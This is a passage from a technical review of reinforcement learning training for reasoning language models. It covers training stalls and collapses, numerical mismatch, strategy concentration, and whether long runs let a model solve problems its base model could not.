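with β as the strength of the penalty. This reaches its maximum at d = g/(2β). Beyond that point the penalty costs more than the extra reward brings, so the model stays where it is even if better settings lie further on. Liu, Diao and colleagues saw this in training: the penalty came to dominate the objective, and the updates shrank.

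To address this, they replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current model, as DeepSeek had done. This resets the KL divergence to zero and lets the model change again. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped rising, rather than at fixed intervals, and they also cleared the optimizer's record of past updates.

When the first stage of the run was extended without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When training continued after the first reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. This is good evidence that the model could still improve after the first stage, but it comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether the new reference model or the cleared optimizer made the difference.

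### Problems that are all solved or all failed

Uninformative groups, in which all rollouts are correct or all are wrong, become common late in training. In *BroRL*, a later Nvidia project, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a model that had already been trained for 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per problem, only 41% of the answers were still useful for training.

Harder problems can restore the signal if the model solves them at least occasionally. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made such problems by chaining GSM8K questions, so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. They rewarded only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on single questions, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to five. The comparison runs used the same total compute but trained only on single questions, on a mixture of all lengths, or only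 on chains of five. The table shows percent accuracy on new chains.

| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Mixture of all lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Increasing length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

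The success rates explain much of this. The untrained model solved 3.6% of the five-question chains. If all these chains were equally hard, 75% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct answer. After training on chains of up to four questions, the model solved 9.2% of the five-question chains, which would lower that share to 46% under the same assumption.

Motwani and colleagues also derive this effect. If q_j is the chance of getting step j right after getting all earlier ones right, the chance of solving a chain of h questions is

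$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$$

and the ratio of signal to noise in an update is proportional to N × s_h, where N is the number of rollouts. Since s_h shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, training directly on long chains takes exponentially many rollouts. With the gradual increase, the number grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that each added question calls for a separate skill and that the model keeps the skills it learned on shorter chains.

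Training on the mixture did far worse than no training at all on chains of two or more. A weak signal alone does not explain this, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The comparison with training on single questions is more informative. A thousand steps on single questions barely improved accuracy on longer chains, while gradually increasing the chain length kept producing gains up to the last stage. But a thousand steps is still a modest run, and the experiment does not show how long this method would delay a stall in a run of several thousand.

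### Cut-off answers

Every run has a limit on answer length. An answer that reaches it is cut off before giving a result and earns no reward, even if the reasoning was sound. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem would reach the right answer, but one hits the limit. The other seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the unfinished one gets −2.65, so the update lowers the probability of every token in a sound but unfinished solution. Without the limit, all eight would have earned the same reward, and the group would have had no effect on the update.

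Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were being cut off at the length limit. If unfinished answers occurred at random, 81% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one at a rate of 10%, compared with 15% at a rate of 1%.

Long answers may also result from failure, because a failing model can write without stopping. In the third stage of Nvidia's run, answers suddenly became longer because the model repeated itself and did not produce the marker that ends an answer. Liu, Diao and colleagues then penalized answers that failed to end properly, which modestly shortened the model's answers. However, the two *JustRL* variants that levelled off early suggest that penalizing length can limit improvement.

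### Numerical mismatch

The rounding differences that lowered the ceiling of the ScaleRL baseline can also make a run collapse. They arise because the program that writes answers and the one that updates the weights add numbers in different orders, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The average difference in a token's probability is tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) found some tokens whose probability was about 2.7 times as high in one program as in the other.

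To test whether such differences alone can make a run fail, the researchers built VeXact, a program that generates answers with the same model code and the same fixed order of additions as the training program. Its probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. They compared it with vLLM, a standard program for generating answers, and kept everything else the same.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping limit. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME 2024 score to 0.534.

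A second experiment used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on one machine with eight GPUs. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and a common way of calculating the update, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero between steps 1,610 and 1,665. At step 1,500, the run still appeared to be recovering. Other random seeds, a second data set and a small Llama model led to the same conclusion, though all the experiments used mathematics problems.

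The study also explains why two common ways of calculating the update fail. GRPO compares a token's current probability with its old one. If the training program recalculates the old probability, the comparison doesn't account for a different program having sampled the token, which skews the update. If the old probability comes from the program that wrote the answer, the comparison is correct, but the update still improves the training program's version of the model, and some of that improvement is lost when the other program writes the next answers. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

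In the first case, average KL divergence, a usual warning sign, stayed nearly flat for 700 steps although the reward was already falling. The remedy that came closest to VeXact weighted each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap, and discarded whole answers when the total difference between those probabilities was too large.

### Mismatch as an optimization problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch grows during a run because large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects. In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), they trained two Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller one collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the mismatch stayed small. If the mismatch were only a fixed rounding error, the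 learning rate should not affect it.

Leaving out bias, the expected improvement from one update is at least about

$$\eta\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,V$$

where η is the learning rate, ∇J is the true gradient, V is the variance of the noise and L measures how sharply the gradient can change. Halving η halves the progress but cuts the harm from noise to a quarter. In the collapsing run, the size of the measured gradient grew when the true gradient should have been shrinking, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise had taken over.

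A low learning rate from the start would waste the early steps, so the researchers looked for a sign of when to lower it. At around step 100, the average answer in both models grew within a few steps from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Their bound on the error from the mismatch grows with the square of answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They therefore multiplied the step at which answers lengthened by about 1.8 and halved the learning rate each time that many steps had passed, down to a tenth of its initial value. This kept both models stable. In the smaller model, an interval of 250 steps instead of 204 only postponed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from these same two models, so it may not hold for others.

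Zhang and colleagues also tried several ways of reweighting tokens or answers to correct for the mismatch. Only capped weights on individual tokens prevented the collapse. Most of the other methods delayed it but made it worse. Switching to a more precise number format did not help. Training on only a quarter of the problems did not make the collapse happen sooner, so repeating data was not the main cause.

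The two studies are compatible. The VeXact experiments are stronger evidence about the cause, because removing the mismatch eliminated the collapse. The learning-rate experiments suggest why a mismatch that is harmless at step 100 can cause a collapse at step 300. A 200-step comparison of methods would miss this problem.

### Concentration on one strategy

In an October study, *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) look for the cause of collapse in the models' answers instead of the software. They saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, or GRPO plus either of two penalties on drift.

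Their explanation begins with the effect that training on one answer has on another. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i. An update on answer j with advantage A_j then changes that log-probability by about

$$\eta\,A_j\,U_i \cdot U_j$$

Two answers belong to the same strategy if this product is positive when the advantage is positive and if updates on other answers affect both similarly. On MATH-500, these groups largely matched methods that a person would recognize as different.

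Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO move nearly all of the probability for a problem onto a single strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate on varied problems. If both hold, accuracy must eventually break down. As a warning sign they propose an index that needs little extra computation:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\lVert \sum_i v_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

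Here v_i is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. The index is about 1 when 16 answers are unrelated and 16 when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013. In the GRPO run shown, the index passed this threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell, so passing it signals a risk of collapse but gives little indication of when.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model hints towards four different strategies for each problem and adds a penalty when some grow faster than others. It stayed stable and scored highest for both Qwen models on all four tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2026, where Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best standard method. With four answers to each of 30 problems, that is 68 correct answers against 52, a difference of about two standard errors. The hints without the penalty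 brought little or no improvement.

Collapse is probably less inevitable than the theory suggests. *JustRL* ran GRPO with a raised clipping limit for 4,380 steps without a collapse, and the VeXact runs with GRPO stayed stable although nothing in them preserved a variety of strategies. Huang and colleagues allow for occasional exceptions. Accuracy also did not collapse on their multiple-choice science test, GPQA, and they attribute this to the test having only four possible answers. Their experiments do not separate the effects of concentration and numerical mismatch, so concentration could be a cause of the collapse or just happen alongside it.

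### Nvidia's eight stages

In July 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues described a prolonged Nvidia run that developed several of these faults one after another. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs, and intervened each time the run had trouble.

| Stage | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics, code, science and puzzles; 8,000-token limit; 16 rollouts per problem | Scores rose, then became unstable |
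| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Answers suddenly lengthened and repeated themselves |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for answers that do not end properly | Answers shortened, then gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 rollouts per problem, two resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 rollouts per problem | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

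By the end, the average score had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The results section gives slightly higher figures for three, including 15.7 for mathematics. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box when the puzzles required answer tags.

The run shows that a small model can keep improving for much longer than most experiments last, but the improvement can't be attributed to duration alone, because the problems, the reward, the number of rollouts and the length limit all changed during training. Only the second stage comes close to testing the effect of more training by itself, and even that stage followed a reset. Liu, Diao and colleagues also decided when to intervene by watching scores on parts of the tests they later reported, such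 as AIME 2024, so some of the final gain may reflect choices that happened to suit those tests.

### More steps or more rollouts

*BroRL* includes the control that the eight-stage run lacked. Liu, Lu and colleagues took a model trained for 3,000 steps with the second version of Nvidia's recipe and continued training it in two separate runs on 64 GPUs, one that kept 16 rollouts per problem and one that used 512.

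| Continuation | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Their explanation concerns tokens that the model does not happen to sample. In a simplified analysis of a single update, sampled tokens always help to shift probability towards correct ones, but unsampled tokens can shift it either way. The expected contribution of a token with probability p is proportional to

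$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

where N is the number of rollouts. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 draws, but only a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 512. More rollouts also make mixed results more likely, and the share of useful answers rose from 41% to 62%.

After similar amounts of time, the two continuations' mathematics scores differed by 0.83 points. About two thirds of that gap comes from AIME 2024, where they scored 57.7% and 54.4%. The model with 512 rollouts did slightly worse on three of the other five mathematics tests. Liu, Lu and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, which reduces but does not remove the noise. If results vary between attempts as much as Hochlehnert and colleagues found for similar models, the two AIME tests alone give the gap a standard error of about 0.44 points. The gap is then a little under two standard errors, before counting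 noise from the other four tests.

Random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The model trained with 512 rollouts also scored higher on code and puzzles, by 0.74 and 1.37 points. A paired comparison of the two models on more than 10,000 problems found an average advantage of 0.33 points, nearly five times its standard error.

But this shows only that the two trained models differ. Each continuation ran once, and another random seed might have given a different result. In the ScaleRL experiments, the fitted ceilings of identical runs varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction. The second continuation also used 128 problems per step instead of 512, eight times as many answers per step in total, and a learning rate 2.8 times as high. Together, the changes probably give a real but small advantage, and *BroRL* can't show how much of it comes from the 512 rollouts.

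### What a plateau proves

The plateau in *BroRL* is uncertain. Liu, Lu and colleagues say that the run with 16 rollouts stagnated and degraded, but its final scores were above the starting point in all three areas, and its code score was still rising. Its mathematics score fell from 62.08 to 62.02, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

The continuation was also short compared with the run before it, since going from 3,000 to 3,535 steps is less than a quarter of a doubling. Mathematics scores rose 0.33 points over that stretch, which on a log-linear curve would be about 1.4 points per doubling. Given the noise in the AIME scores, the true rate could be anything from slightly negative to about five points per doubling. Scores that look flat over a few hundred late steps can therefore still be rising fast enough to matter over another 10,000 steps.

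A well-measured plateau shows that a similar amount of further training with the same model, problems and settings will probably bring little improvement. It does not prove that the model has reached its limit. Scores in Nvidia's second stage rose after a reset, and R1-Zero's scores jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers. The case for a real limit is stronger if the training logs rule out the known faults. This means that plenty of groups contain both right and wrong answers, few answers are cut off, the reference policy is close to the current model, and the generation and training programs compute matching probabilities.

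A collapse is even weaker evidence about the model, since training from the same weights on the same problems ended at a score of 0.067 on AIME 2024 with one program but reached 0.534 with another. A rise in score after a change of settings doesn't prove that the change caused it unless a second run continues for just as long without the change.

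## Whether longer training solves problems the base model could not

A run that avoids stalls and collapses can raise pass@1 for thousands of steps. Researchers disagree about whether such a run also lets the model solve problems that the base model (the model before RL) could not. Some think RL only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, while others think it also adds new ones, at least if training lasts long enough.

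### Out of reach at a given number of attempts

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so no solution is impossible for it. "Could not solve" therefore has to mean "did not solve in k attempts", where k is usually between about 100 and 1,000. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. On a hypothetical test with two problems, for example, RL could raise the model's success rate on Problem 1 from 30% to 90% but lower it on Problem 2 from 2% to 0.01%, perhaps because the trained model always uses a method that suits only Problem 1.

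| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

Pass@1 almost triples, yet the base model scores higher when each model gets seven or more attempts. If training had instead raised the success rate on Problem 2 from 0.01% to 2%, average pass@256 would have risen from 51% to 99.7%. The model would seem to have learned to solve a new problem, although the base model could already produce the solution on rare attempts.

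### Coverage over 450 steps

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL models did better with only a few answers per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 answers per problem.

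The base models also solved most of the problems that the RL models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a math problem may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain the base models' lead on the problems they checked.

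To see how coverage changes during training, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on MATH-500 and on 821 held-out problems from the same source as the training problems.

| Step | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
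| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the held-out problems, coverage fell by 0.8 points in the first 150 steps, 1.7 in the next 150 and 2.7 in the last, a total loss of about 43 problems. A run that stopped at step 150 would have shown most of the gain in pass@1, little of the loss in coverage, and an increase in coverage on MATH-500.

The same caution applies to their finding that six RL algorithms perform similarly. The GRPO scores in that comparison are identical to those at step 150, so the other algorithms probably trained for about as long. The algorithms' held-out coverage ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. They had lost little coverage by then, so they could not yet differ much in the size of that loss.

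This run lasted only 450 steps, but the model saw each training problem about 29 times. By the end it solved 42.5% of the training problems on a single attempt, but only 28.3% of the held-out ones. The repetition may have caused some of the loss in coverage, and a run with more problems might lose less. The other runs were also short. A released programming model had trained for 832 steps, and a test with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 stopped at 220. The extra rollouts raised coverage slightly, but the base model still had higher coverage at large k.

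Yue and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only some of the lost coverage, so low entropy was only part of the cause. Unlike RL, distillation increased coverage. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions had higher coverage than its base model at every k. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore solve more problems than the base model does, even if these RL runs did not produce that gain.

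### The claim that coverage recovers later

Nvidia's researchers, who trained a small model for thousands of steps, object that such studies stop before new abilities have time to develop. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They argue that coverage shrinks during an early exploitation stage and can grow during a later exploration stage.

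The account starts from the score z that the model gives each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities. If the advantages average out to zero, their formula for the expected change in the score of token v simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\,A(v)$$

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the token's probability and A(v) is its advantage. A rare token changes slowly even if it is very good, because the model seldom samples it.

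Yao and colleagues illustrate the two stages with a toy model that has three possible actions. One is common and good, one is common and worthless, and one is rare but better than both. At first, training shifts probability from the worthless action to the good one, while the rare action's probability hardly changes. Once the good action dominates, the average reward is close to that action's reward. If the model then samples the rare action, that action's reward is above average and the good action's is below, so training shifts probability to the rare one.

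This mechanism does not transfer easily to verifiable rewards. In the toy model, training comes to favor the rare action because it earns a higher reward, but a pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same reward. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratios in the update give some correct answers more weight than others, but their derivation sets those ratios to about 1. A more plausible version of the mechanism is that some tokens lead to correct answers more often than others, and so earn a higher average reward.

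The toy model can already solve its problem at the start, because the common action earns a reward. Even the exploration stage only makes the model better at that problem and doesn't lead it to solve a new one. To widen its coverage, a model has to improve on problems where every answer fails. Every advantage is zero on those problems, so any improvement has to carry over from other problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems and measured one trained model per method, so their language-model results do not show how coverage changes over training. GRPO-N, their variant for longer training, lowers the probability of below-average answers without directly reinforcing good ones. The table shows pass@256 in percent.

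| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama, AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

GRPO-N kept more coverage than GRPO in most comparisons, and on AIME 2025 the Qwen model trained with it solved 20 problems, up from the base model's 14. But with the Llama model, both methods lost coverage on all three tests. On MATH-500, by far the largest test, GRPO-N solved about 79 fewer problems than the base model. During GRPO-N training, entropy fell and then rose above its starting level, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model keeps exploring. But more varied answers don't necessarily include more correct ones,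 so the evidence that coverage grows later in training comes mainly from the toy model.

### Problems that stay unsolved

A more direct test is to pick problems that the base model fails and follow them through a longer run. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. In a 1,200-step GRPO run, average pass@8 on these problems rose from about 2% to about 24% by steps 300 to 400 and then levelled off. At the end of the run, the model still failed more than 75% of them in all eight attempts.

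Some of the 147 problems did become solvable, but nearly all of that progress came within the length of a short run, and there was no sign of an exploration stage in the next 800 steps. However, the final test was less thorough than the initial one because it allowed eight attempts per problem instead of 64. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight 66% of the time, but fails all 64 only 4% of the time. Fewer problems would have counted as unsolved if the final test had also allowed 64 attempts.

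Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in a run from Ai2's Olmo 3.1 project, which applied RL for mathematics directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. The average score on AIME 2025 rose during training. Noukhovitch grouped the 30 questions by the base model's success rate. The hard questions were those it failed in all 32 attempts. The rest were divided equally into a medium group, with an average success rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%.

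Most of the gain came from easy questions that the model went from solving sometimes to solving usually. At the end of training, the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard questions. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. Chance alone should have moved a few questions out of the hard group, because a model with a 2% success rate on a question fails 32 attempts in a row about half the time.

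GRPO would produce this effect, because the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. With eight rollouts per problem, about 87% of groups contain a correct answer when the problem is as hard as the easy AIME questions, compared with 27% when it is as hard as the medium ones. Most updates early in training therefore come from the easier problems, and the model improves most on problems like them.

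Noukhovitch proposes a method for the hard problems, called Never Give Up, and has applied it to mathematics and code. Another approach is to help the model until it succeeds. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, the untrained model's pass@8 on the 147 problems rose from 2.2% to 85.4% as a teacher gave it more guidance.

A model that learns to solve problems with help may not do as well without it. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and gave it the physical set-up for the ones it almost never solved. Yang tried five ways of doing this, and none clearly beat plain RL on new problems, although the training was small-scale.

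### Twenty finished models

Yang's main study compares 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. The 20 include two that were trained for a long time, Nvidia's ProRL v2 and the model from the plain 4,380-step *JustRL* run. If long training regularly made new problems solvable, these two should solve problems that their starting models could not.

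Because answers cut off at the length limit count as wrong, Yang splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often among completed answers. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model failed even though it completed all eight of its answers:

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\text{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\text{start}}(q)\Big)$$

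Here n is the number of problems and p is a model's success rate on problem q. U is the set of problems on which the starting model completed eight answers, all of them wrong, and U′ is the corresponding set for the RL model. The subtraction removes wins that come from chance. If both models solve a problem 10% of the time, each has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, so each will sometimes appear to be the only one that can solve it.

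Solving problems the base model could not (reach) added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. It averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set when answers were limited to the length used in each model's training. Yang also sampled again or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of these wins.

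Much of what might look like new ability came from finishing answers within the token limit. This accounted for 82% of the change in score at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and for all of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on problems where the RL models had done better at the 4,000-token limit. The starting models' score rose from 44% to 80%, compared with the RL models' 68% at 4,000 tokens.

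This study is the broadest evidence that long runs rarely extend what a model can solve in mathematics and physics. But most of its starting models had learned from a stronger model's solutions, which widens the range of problems a model can solve before RL begins and may leave RL less to add. The study also didn't test logic puzzles, and ProRL's largest gains were on puzzles that its starting model did badly on.

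### A flat stretch of 450 steps

The strongest case for new ability comes from a task that the model could not have seen. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a set of programming tasks called DELTA. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

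Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Plain GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress, because every answer in every group failed. Sun and colleagues then trained in two phases:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This partial credit improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every case.
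2. The reward went back to all or nothing. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every case. Then the rate shot up, and the model ended up solving the whole family.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for sudden learning after a long period without visible progress. A 300-step run would have looked like a failure, and so would a run stopped 400 steps into the second phase.

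The jump may reflect steady growth from a very small start rather than a sudden discovery. Each step contained 768 answers, so at a success rate of 0.1% the model had, on average, less than one complete solution per step to learn from. As a rough estimate, the training-curve equation of Cheng and colleagues implies that a strategy whose probability rises from 0.1% to 90% spends about 88% of that time below 1%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers that share to about 63%.

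The zero score before training does not prove that the base model could never solve the puzzles. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about 0.023%, but it could have been around one correct program in every 10,000 attempts. The ability was still new for practical purposes, since the model went from no successes at k = 128 to solving every test puzzle.

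More training steps alone were not enough. The model needed partial credit to start learning, and on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit. Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they called for similar reasoning. The model learned HAS almost completely after a stage on another pattern-matching family, but not after a stage on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colors as binary numbers.

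Putting earlier successful programs back into later groups made the jump come sooner but slowed the learning that followed. Showing the model which test cases its program had failed also made the jump come sooner, but training became less stable.

All the HAS puzzles have the same kind of solution, so solving one helps with the rest, whereas a set of competition problems has no shared solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that in a large mixed data set the model sees each hard problem too rarely to build on an occasional success, and that averaging over many problems hides any progress. They recommend separately tracking the problems that the base model never solves.

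### Wider coverage without new strategies

Cheng and colleagues found that coverage can rise or fall even in runs of the same length. They tested Qwen3-14B-Base with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before RL and after 200 steps of their two runs, one on mathematics alone and one with coding problems added. They tested Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same way, but trained it only on the mathematics problems.

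The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, was an exception. The Qwen model trained only on mathematics rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on pass@1 and from 34.0% to 51.0% on pass@1024. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, pass@1024 rose in one Qwen run and fell in the other, so the choice of training problems alone can determine whether it rises or falls.

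Large gains in coverage mostly appeared where the base model had rarely succeeded. The BoxNet result took only 200 steps, so wider coverage does not always require a long run. Researchers who test only mathematics, or only puzzles, can easily mistake the effect of the tasks they chose for the effect of training time.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that wider coverage need not mean new strategies. In their theory, a model chooses from a fixed set of strategies, and RL only changes how often it chooses each one. Suppose the strategies that work for a problem have a combined probability of 1 in 4,096, and the model always carries them out correctly. It then solves the problem within 1,024 attempts about 22% of the time. If RL raises the probability to 0.5%, that figure rises to 99%, so a problem that usually counted as unsolved now nearly always counts as solved. If training lowers the probability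 of working strategies to near zero on other problems, coverage of those problems falls. The net effect depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains.

The theory shows that such reweighting is enough to explain a gain like the one on BoxNet. But it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start, so it cannot rule out that RL creates new ones.

Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies directly. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and had a language model group the answers by main idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the RL model used binary search in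 11 of its 16 answers.

Sixteen answers are too few to show that those strategies are new. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, 44% of 16-answer samples would not include it. Binary search is also a standard technique that was certainly in the model's pretraining data, so at most its use on that question is new.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) provides 181 mathematics problems that could make future tests stricter. At least one of a group of open base models, with up to 8 billion parameters, failed each problem in 1,024 attempts, and there are 41 problems that all the models failed. If a long run enabled a model to solve many of these 41, it would be hard to argue that training had only modestly raised the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. The problems come from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, which many projects use for RL training, so a fair test would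 first have to remove the 41 problems from the training data.

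## Whether results from small models hold for larger ones

Most of the experiments described so far used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. Researchers who test a method on a small model before a large run assume that the larger model's training curve will have the same general shape, and that the method that did best on the small model will also do best on the large one. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

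### A power law from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They trained a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each size, and repeated every configuration three times. Their measure of performance is the test loss L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They fitted

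$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N)$$

where N is the number of parameters, C is the compute in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), k is the slope and E sets the height of the line. The same formula worked when they replaced compute with the number of training problems. The slope depends on the size of the model:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum slope, K_max. In one fit to the base models, K_max was 0.152 and N₀ was 17.4 billion, which gives the following values.

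| Parameters | Slope k | Fall in test loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
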